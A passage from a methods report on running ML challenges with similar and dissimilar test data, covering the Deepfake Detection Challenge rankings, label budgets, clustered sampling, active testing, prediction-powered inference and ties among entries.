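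The reason for OmniMouse's advantage is uncertain. Willeke and colleagues point out that their method can learn from the transitions between one video and the next, which earlier entries could not use. Another possible explanation is that the hosts published responses to every kind of image, including the stripes and dots, for the five mice that did not count towards the score. Entrants therefore had data on the dissimilar conditions, though not from the scored mice. ViV1T's team used all the labelled data from both groups of mice, and its entry almost matched the runner-up on the dissimilar data, despite being clearly behind it on natural films. OmniMouse may have benefited in the same way.

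More exposure to such images brought no obvious further gain. The large OmniMouse model was trained on 323 recording sessions, which included stripes, dots and noise. An average of several copies of it scored 0.288 on the dissimilar data, while an average of five small models scored 0.296. But Willeke and colleagues froze most of the large model before adapting it to the scored mice, so it may not have reached its best possible score.

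Neither result is an independent retest. Several of OmniMouse's builders had organised Sensorium, and they used its original test recordings. *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* used DwiseNeuro to reconstruct, from a mouse's neural activity, the film it was watching, and reports an improved score of 0.301 on the natural films. The reconstructed clips were natural films too, so their quality is little evidence of how the model would handle anything else.

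### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle in 2019 and 2020, with a million dollars in prizes and 2,114 teams. Entrants had to estimate the probability that a ten-second clip contained a swapped face. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company paid actors to appear in the videos and made fakes from the footage with several programs.

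The training set had 119,154 of these clips. The public test set had another 4,000, with different actors and one more method of making fakes. Of the 10,000 private clips, half came from the same project and half were real videos from the internet, some of them deepfakes. Even the first half differed somewhat from the training data. It had new actors, and the hosts had altered about 79% of the clips, for example by blurring them or adding a flower crown, whereas the training clips were unaltered.

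The hosts also tried to mislead models that relied on one shortcut. Deepfake channels on YouTube often display a logo, and a model trained on YouTube videos, which the rules banned, might treat the logo as a sign of a fake. The hosts therefore put such logos only on genuine clips.

The metric was log loss, which depends on the probability *p*ᵢ that an entry gave for clip *i* being fake:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

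Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a fake clip and 0 for a genuine one, and lower scores are better. An entry that predicts 0.5 for every clip scores 0.693. The hosts pooled all the private clips, so the two kinds of data had equal weight.

| Team, in final order | All private clips | Similar clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
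| NTechLab | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

Seferbekov's winning entry ranked fourth of the five on the similar clips but first on the internet clips. NTechLab ranked first on the similar clips and last on the internet clips. If the hosts had used only similar data, Seferbekov would not have won.

The order nearly reverses because these five entries have almost the same overall score, which is roughly the average of the two halves. An entry that is much better than the others on one half must therefore be worse on the other. Shortcuts can produce a similar falling line, but they aren't needed to explain this one. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that entries that did well on one kind of clip tended to do well on the other.

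The internet scores are also hard to interpret. The winner's 0.6605 is barely better than answering 0.5 every time, and NTechLab's 0.7039 is worse. The best entries could still partly tell real internet clips from fakes, with an AUC of 0.734, but they were too confident in their answers. Log loss penalises confident mistakes severely. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.2 at 70% confidence. An entry can therefore improve its score on unfamiliar clips by moving all its answers towards 0.5, without getting better at spotting fakes.

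Other figures suggest that this affected the result. Precision is the share of flagged clips that are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that an entry flags. Dolhansky and colleagues give each team's precision on the internet clips at three levels of recall. NTechLab matched the winner, Seferbekov, at the lowest level and had higher precision at the other two, by 82% to 76% and by 55% to 54%. With a metric that ignored confidence, NTechLab might have beaten Seferbekov on both kinds of data. Log loss suits a host that wants calibrated probabilities, but a host that mainly wants to know which entry recognises unfamiliar fakes should also report the AUC for each half.

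### Later deepfake challenges

New ways of making fakes keep appearing, so a detector must cope with kinds of fakes that its developers have not seen. *DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which entrants supplied these unfamiliar fakes. Teams making fakes and teams building detectors took turns for six weeks, and the organisers scored each detector on the previous week's fakes. The detection teams could train only on one released dataset and material made from it.

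In the last week, the median AUC of the detectors was 0.60, but the best reached 0.94. The top three teams had all made varied fakes from the released data to imitate methods they had not seen. Peng and colleagues add that many of the challenge's fakes contained noise designed to deceive detectors, and that two of the three teams had also trained on images with this kind of noise. This is good evidence that preparing for a range of changes can work, although the detection teams could submit ten times a day and so had many chances to adapt to the current fakes.

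A year later, the organisers ran the detectors on one public test set and two private ones. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports that most detectors missed fakes more often than they raised false alarms, and suggests this happened because they overlooked unfamiliar types of fake.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes how the hosts retested the leading entries before naming a winner. They had released the test clips 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. Because they could not rule out that a team had labelled the clips by hand, they also ran the top teams' programs on a second, secret set and used those results to decide the order. The ranking hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the leaders had not tuned their models to the public clips, but weaker evidence that the models would work on new kinds of fake, because the same shortcut could work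 on both sets.

### How often the dissimilar data changed the winner

These results do not establish how often dissimilar data changes a challenge's ranking. It changed the order at the top of the Deepfake Detection Challenge but did not change the winner of Sensorium. The winner of PRINCE, the challenge on shoppers' behaviour, also came first on every domain. Whether the ranking changed in Algonauts depends on how the other teams did on the sitcom.

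The effect is also hard to see in challenges that combine the two scores. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) describes Mouse vs. AI 2025, in which entrants trained simulated animals to find their way by sight. The hosts scored entries by a weighted average of their success rates under normal conditions and under visual changes that the hosts had kept secret. An entry could win without coming first on either score, so readers need both scores to know why it won.

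Even with both scores, a comparison of rankings can understate the effect of the dissimilar data. Teams in Algonauts knew from the start that the prize would depend on unfamiliar films. Eren and colleagues chose their models by leaving out whole films, and TRIBE's team sometimes hid the sound, picture or text during training so that the model could work without one of them. If the hosts had announced a contest on *Friends* alone, some teams would probably have submitted different models. Re-ranking the actual entries by their *Friends* scores would not show who would have won it.

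The teams that reach a dissimilar test are also a selected group. About a tenth of the Algonauts teams appeared in the final phase, and five of the 22 Sensorium teams entered the second track. In DFGC 2022, the organisers asked 13 teams for their programs and eight sent them. Some of the missing teams may have expected to do badly, while others may have lacked the time or computing power. One of them may have had an entry that generalised better than the winner's.

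Selective publication is another source of bias. Hosts have less reason to write up their results if the dissimilar data turned out to be mislabelled, or so hard that every entry failed, than if the winner did well. Teams that place highly are also more likely to describe their methods, so it is difficult to find out what the unsuccessful entries had in common. Hosts could reduce this bias by committing in advance to publish every entry's score on both kinds of data.

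## What happens when labelled data is scarce

Facebook could pay actors to produce more than 100,000 labelled clips for the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Many hosts have only a few thousand labels, because an expert has to supply each one. A mixed test set makes the shortage worse, because the host has to split its labels among the training, public test and private test sets, then divide each test set into similar and dissimilar parts.

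### Dividing a fixed stock of labels

Suppose the conservation group has 4,000 labelled clips, 50 from each of 20 stations in each of four seasons. To test entries on new stations and seasons, it holds back ten stations and two seasons. That leaves 20 of the 80 combinations, or 1,000 clips, for training. Holding back half the levels of each factor leaves a quarter of the combinations when two factors are crossed, and an eighth when three are. Anderson-Cook and colleagues held back half of the street layouts and half of the source positions, so their training set could cover at most a quarter of the combinations. They could do this because their simulator made as many runs as they needed.

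The other 3,000 birdsong clips can serve as dissimilar test data, but the similar test data must come from the remaining 1,000. If the group splits 500 of these evenly between the public and private sets, teams have 500 clips to train on and the private set has 250 similar clips. The standard error for an entry with 80% accuracy is then 2.5 percentage points, even if the clips are independent. The smaller training set also changes what the challenge measures. Entries trained on ten stations in two seasons will probably cope less well with new places than entries trained on all 20 stations, and the best method for 500 clips may not be the best for 4,000.

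Entrants face the same problem with the data they receive. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes an entry to the ARC Prize, the challenge with coloured grid puzzles. Only 120 public puzzles matched the difficulty of the hidden ones, and McGovern wanted to train on nearly all of them. For two of the three models, McGovern held back only ten to test the final training step. Neither model solved any of the ten. On the hidden puzzles, one scored 4.25% and the other 1.27%. A model with a true success rate of 4.25% would fail all ten puzzles 65% of the time, so the test could not distinguish between them. McGovern calls the test's results too noisy to be informative.

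### How many labels a comparison needs

A host can calculate in advance how many clips it needs to tell two entries apart. It has to choose a significance level, which is the chance of finding a lead when there is none, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a lead that is real. Let *q* be the share of clips on which only one of the two entries is right, and δ the true lead. With the paired comparison described earlier, the number of independent clips is

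$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\frac{q - \delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84.

| True lead | Clips needed if *q* is 10% | Clips needed if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |

The formula is a special case of one in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point lead requires 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. With the 250 similar clips from the budget above and *q* at 10%, the host could reliably detect a lead of about 5.5 points or more.

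Some entries, such as language models, may give a different answer each time they receive the same input. The host can reduce this noise without new labels by running each entry several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable lead from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs help less and less because they don't reduce the noise that comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

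A host may also want to show that a lead differs between the similar and dissimilar clips. This takes many more labels, because the host has to subtract one uncertain lead from another. If each part has *n* clips and *s*_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences, then

$$SE(\bar d_{\text{dissimilar}} - \bar d_{\text{similar}}) = \sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

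Each part needs twice as many clips to cancel the factor of √2, so the host needs four times as many in total as it would to measure a lead of that size on one part. Showing that a lead changes by two points takes about 3,900 clips of each kind when *q* is 10%. Large reversals take fewer clips to establish. Entry A led entry B by two points on familiar stations and trailed by six in the new region, a change of eight points. If the two entries disagree on 14% of clips, about 340 independent clips of each kind would be enough to show that change.

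### Clips from the same station

These figures assume independent clips, and clips from one station are not independent. They share a recorder, a background and often the same individual birds, so an entry tends to do well or badly on many of them together. The effective sample size is the number of independent clips that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

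Here *m* is the number of clips per station, and *r* is the correlation between results on two clips from the same station. The table uses *r* = 0.1.

| Stations | Clips per station | Total clips | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |

A second thousand clips from the same ten stations adds the equivalent of four independent clips, while a thousand from ten new stations adds 92. The effective sample size from ten stations cannot exceed 10/*r*, which is 100 here, however many clips the host labels.

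B's six-point lead in the new region would be about five standard errors if A and B disagreed on 14% of 1,000 independent clips. But the clips come from only ten stations, and if the paired differences have a correlation of 0.1 within stations, the standard error rises from 1.2 points to 3.9 and the lead is only about 1.6 standard errors. With so few stations, the usual cutoff of two standard errors is also too lenient, and a host who compares the ten station averages should require about 2.3. With the same correlation, the same lead on 1,000 clips from 100 stations would be 3.7 standard errors.

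How much clustering matters depends on the task. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured its effect on a small language model's scores on school maths problems made from templates with interchangeable details. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much the score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Qiu also examined 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the correlation within projects was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

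A host therefore needs to estimate *r* for its own task, which it can do by running existing software on labelled clips from a range of stations. In Qiu's maths experiment, estimates from fewer than 15 source questions were much less reliable than those from 15 or more. For the programming tasks, the results of three earlier programs were enough to predict the variation for a typical new one. The correlation still differed from program to program, so the host can use an estimate made before the challenge for planning but should recalculate it from the final entries.

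The formula also assumes that the stations are a small sample of the places the host cares about. If the group wanted software for only those ten stations, differences between stations would add no uncertainty, because the test would already include all of them. Qiu found that drawing eight of the ten eligible software projects, with five tasks from each, gave slightly more stable scores than drawing 40 tasks at random.

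For a host who wants software for new places, a new station is usually worth more than new clips from an old one. But a new station may also cost more, since someone has to travel there and install a recorder. If setting up a station costs *C* and labelling a clip costs *c*, the most economical number of clips per station is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

Suppose a station costs as much as labelling 100 clips, and *r* is 0.1. The best number of clips per station is then 30. A budget equal to the price of 5,000 labels would pay for 38 stations with 30 clips each, or 25 stations with 100 each. The 38 stations give 1,140 clips with an effective sample size of 292, while the 25 stations give 2,500 clips with an effective sample size of only 229.

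### Simulated recordings and reused stations

A simulator provides labels with almost no effort, and Anderson-Cook and colleagues built their whole challenge on one. The conservation group could more simply mix recorded calls into unlabelled background sound from many new stations. It would know which clips contain an added call, although someone would have to check that the bird was not already calling in the background. The main assumption is that the artificial clips differ from the training clips in the same ways as real clips from new stations do. An added call may lack the muffling that a real forest produces, and the mixing could leave a trace that reveals which clips contain an added call, as in the SETI challenge.

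Nobody has measured how much simulation improved the radiation challenge. The hosts believe their more varied simulator may have led to much better entries, but they did not run a second contest with the old simulator. Simulation is most useful for testing whether entries rely on a particular shortcut. Yu and colleagues describe artificial datasets in which one feature causes the answer and has the same effect in every domain, while another feature has a link to the answer that changes between domains. If an entry does badly when only the second link changes, the host knows that it relied on the second feature. But doing well on such data is weak evidence that an entry will work at a real station, which may have features that nobody thought to simulate.

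Altered copies of one recording also count as a single source. A host who adds rain to a clip should keep the original and the copy on the same side of the split. This is easy to get wrong. Qiu divided the maths templates separately within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions in the smaller part were also in the larger one, because templates of different difficulty came from the same questions.

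Another way to save labels is leave-one-domain-out testing, the method of leaving out each station in turn that teams can also use to choose their final entries. With 20 stations of 50 clips, every clip serves as both training data and dissimilar test data, and no station has to be set aside permanently. The test covers 20 changes of conditions instead of the few that a fixed split would allow. It has three drawbacks:

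- It scores a training method, since each station's score comes from a different model.
- Twenty stations in one forest may have much in common that a second region lacks. In Algonauts, for example, the third-placed team scored much higher on the released films it left out than on the secret ones.
- Teams know the labels, so the host cannot award a prize on scores that teams calculate for themselves.

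A host can avoid the last problem by collecting programs that train a model from scratch and running them on hidden stations. With ten hidden stations, the host would have to train every entry ten times, so this is realistic only for a few finalists or small models.

### Labelling only some of the clips

Recording sound costs much less than labelling it, so a host may have thousands of unlabelled clips from the new region but only enough money to label a few hundred. The host can save many labels by waiting until the entries are in and labelling only the clips on which they disagree. When two entries give the same answer on a clip, they are both right or both wrong, so its label doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If A and B disagree on 140 of 1,000 clips, labelling those 140 gives the same estimate of B's lead as labelling all 1,000. If they disagree on a tenth of clips,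 only about 195 of the 1,950 needed to detect a two-point lead require labels.

This method makes no assumptions about the new region, so it works under any shift. It requires a metric that averages over clips, such as accuracy, and a small number of finalists, because at least two of 100 entries will disagree on most clips. It also doesn't show how accurate each entry is, and to estimate that, the host has to label a random sample of the other clips too. The 140 labels come from ten stations, so they are evidence about only those stations.

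*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to many candidates. The method starts from the answers on which the models agree, selects examples to label that would best separate the leading candidates, and updates its estimate of which is best after each label. On 26 test tasks, it reduced the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. Its reliance on consensus could be a weakness in a challenge, because if most entries use the same shortcut, they will agree on wrong answers in the new region, and the method will probably need more labels to correct its estimate.

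*Active testing* has a different purpose, which is to estimate one entry's score precisely. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced the approach. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts how likely the entry is to be wrong on each unlabelled clip.
2. The host picks clips at random but favours those with a high predicted error.
3. An expert labels the chosen clips.
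4. The host gives each result a weight that offsets its chance of selection, so a clip that was three times as likely to be picked counts a third as much.

The weights keep the estimate correct on average even if the surrogate is poor, but a poor surrogate makes it noisier. Suppose an entry is wrong on 20% of clips in the new region. The surrogate flags a fifth of the clips as risky, and the host spends half of its labels on those. Compared with random selection, the host needs only 40% as many labels if the flagged clips contain 90% of the errors, but 60% more if they contain 10%. The second case is a real risk when a shortcut fails on the dissimilar data, because a surrogate that learned from familiar stations may predict a low risk of error on the clips where the shortcut gives wrong answers.

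*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. On two collections of photographs, ordinary active testing gave larger errors than random labelling even without dissimilar data, probably because the surrogate was bad at predicting where the model would fail. A host who uses active testing should therefore choose some clips completely at random, which limits how large any weight can become. The host can also monitor the method as labels arrive, using an error estimate that *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) provides for this purpose.

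### Adding predictions to a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a few expert labels with many cheap ones from a program. The conservation group could use its existing bird-detection software to label 10,000 clips from the new region and ask experts to label 200 others. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(Z_j - \lambda g_j\big)$$

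Here *L* is the number of clips with expert labels and *U* the number without. *Z*ⱼ is 1 if the entry agrees with the expert and 0 if not, *g*ⱼ is the same for agreement with the software, and λ sets how much weight the software gets. Suppose λ is 1 and the entry agrees with the software on 85% of the 10,000 clips without expert labels. On the 200 clips with expert labels, it agrees with the software 86% of the time but with the experts only 78% of the time. Agreement with the software therefore overstates agreement with the experts by eight points, and the corrected estimate is 77%.

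For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the software is biased. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between *Z* and *g*. With the best λ and very many unlabelled clips, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of expert labels needed, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. In practice the host has to estimate the best λ from the same few labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method then beats expert labels alone only if the correlation is above a threshold that depends on the number of labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of labels and warns that treating predictions as true labels leads researchers to plan for too few.

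The expert labels must come from the region that the host wants to measure. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) explains that the standard method assumes the labelled and unlabelled inputs have the same distribution. Suppose the group had expert labels only from the familiar stations, where the software's estimate is one point too high. The group would apply that one-point correction to the new region and report 84% instead of 77%. A random sample of 200 labelled clips from the new region avoids this error. But the software will probably be less accurate there, so the savings will be smaller than a trial on familiar stations would suggest.

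*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* uses the same correction to make active testing less dependent on the surrogate. In Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' experiments, combining the two usually gave a smaller error than random labelling or active testing alone, but one setting did no better than random labelling on one of the photograph collections.

### Predicting accuracy without any labels

Several methods try to predict how well a model will do on new data without labels for that data. One sets a threshold on the model's confidence so that the share of familiar clips above it equals the model's accuracy on those clips. The share of new clips above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy in the new region.

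In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 sets of dissimilar data, using 1,444 trained models. For each set, they compared the predicted ranking of the models with their true ranking and called a method effective if the rank correlation was above 0.7. The table gives some of the results.

| Dissimilar data | What changed | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|
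| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and other damage | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds of photographs | 9 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the slides | 2 |
| iWildCam | Locations of camera traps | 0 |
| TerraInc | Locations of camera traps | 0 |
| CelebA | Hair colour of blond men, after training on mostly blonde women | 0 |

The methods worked well on artificially damaged data, which earlier studies had mostly used to test them. They failed on images from camera traps in new places, the closest match to the birdsong challenge. They also failed when a shortcut the models had learned didn't hold in the test data. Models that had learned to associate blond hair with women were confidently wrong about blond men, so a method that relies on confidence will overrate them. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which backgrounds are misleading cues to the type of bird, one method ranked the models in almost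 exactly the reverse order (a rank correlation of −0.96).

A host should therefore not use these methods to choose a winner on dissimilar data. They may still help the host decide which of several unlabelled regions an expert should label first, because a wrong prediction would then affect only the order of labelling.

### Intervals and ties

When the test set is small, the host also needs to be careful with the usual 95% interval, which Miller recommends and which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval is too narrow for small samples. In its simulations with 100 independent questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If an entry gets 20 out of 20 clips right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the entry's true accuracy is certain to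 be 100%.

They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For an observed accuracy *p̂* on *n* clips, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with *z* = 1.96. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The dispute between the two papers matters little with a thousand or more independent clips. But ten stations are a small sample even if each supplies 100 clips, and the Wilson interval does not account for clustering.

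For clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, drawn from a common distribution. In their simulations, it was the only method whose intervals were right at every sample size, although they generated the data from the same kind of model, which gave the method an advantage. Another common approach is to resample whole stations from the test set many times and measure how much the score varies. Qiu found that this worked poorly with few sources. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% with two software projects. Widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), with *r* estimated from other data, raised the figure to between 93% and 98%.

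With wider intervals, the host will often be unable to tell which of the leading entries is best. Escalante and colleagues advise hosts to decide in advance whether they will declare ties. They also say that in most countries the law requires organisers of scientific contests to keep chance out of the result, since otherwise the contest could fall under gambling rules. If the prize depends on which ten stations the host happened to visit, it is hard to argue that the contest meets this requirement.

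One workable rule is to compare every entry with the leader and declare a tie whenever the paired difference could plausibly be zero, allowing for clustering. Comparing neighbours in the ranking would be a mistake, because first could tie with second and second with third even though first is clearly better than third. Under the first rule, A and B would tie, and second to fourth place in Algonauts probably would too. A tie means only that the test could not separate the entries. If the test set is small enough, every competent entry will tie, and the host will have run a challenge without learning which is best.

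### Retesting the finalists

Scarce labels are often better used on a second test of the tied entries. The host can save some stations for this test and label only the clips on which the finalists disagree. Suppose A and B are retested on 1,000 clips, 25 from each of 40 new stations. With *r* = 0.1, the effective sample size is 294. If the two entries again disagree on 14% of clips, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the host has about an 80% chance of confirming a true six-point lead by labelling only about 140 clips.

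The host should judge the retest without adding in the earlier results, because B became a finalist partly through a high score that may have been lucky. For the same reason, the true lead is probably smaller than six points. If it is three points, this retest has less than a 30% chance of confirming it. The host should therefore make the retest large enough to detect the smallest lead that would matter in practice, and state in the rules what happens if the finalists tie again.

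### When to drop the mixed design

Before publishing any data, the host should calculate the smallest lead its dissimilar test set could detect. With ten stations of 100 clips each, *r* = 0.1, and entries that disagree on 14% of clips, that lead is more than ten points. Leads at the top of a challenge are usually much smaller, so a ranking based on such a set would depend heavily on luck.

Before giving up the design, the host can save labels by first dropping the public dissimilar set, which uses up stations and shows teams what the new conditions are like. The host can also shrink the similar test set, which does not need to be precise if it only helps explain low scores in the new region. Fifty clips from different familiar stations are enough to distinguish an entry that scores 57% there from one that scores 94%. The host can then use the saved labels for new stations.

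If there are still too few labels for both parts, the host should keep the part that matches its purpose. A group that will use the software only at its existing stations needs only similar data from other days. A group that needs software for new places should keep the dissimilar data if the data covers enough stations for a useful comparison, perhaps 30 or more. Teams can estimate their own accuracy on familiar stations from the released clips.

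The hardest case is a host that needs software for new places but has recordings from only three or four places. It could rank entries on similar data and publish the dissimilar scores without a prize. This is reasonable if earlier tests on the same task have shown that entries keep nearly the same order in new places, but not if the host suspects that entries rely on a shortcut, because ranking on similar data would then favour those that rely on it most. Such a host would do better to release all its recordings, ask teams to report how well their methods do when they leave out each station in turn, and postpone the prize until it has labelled clips from more places.
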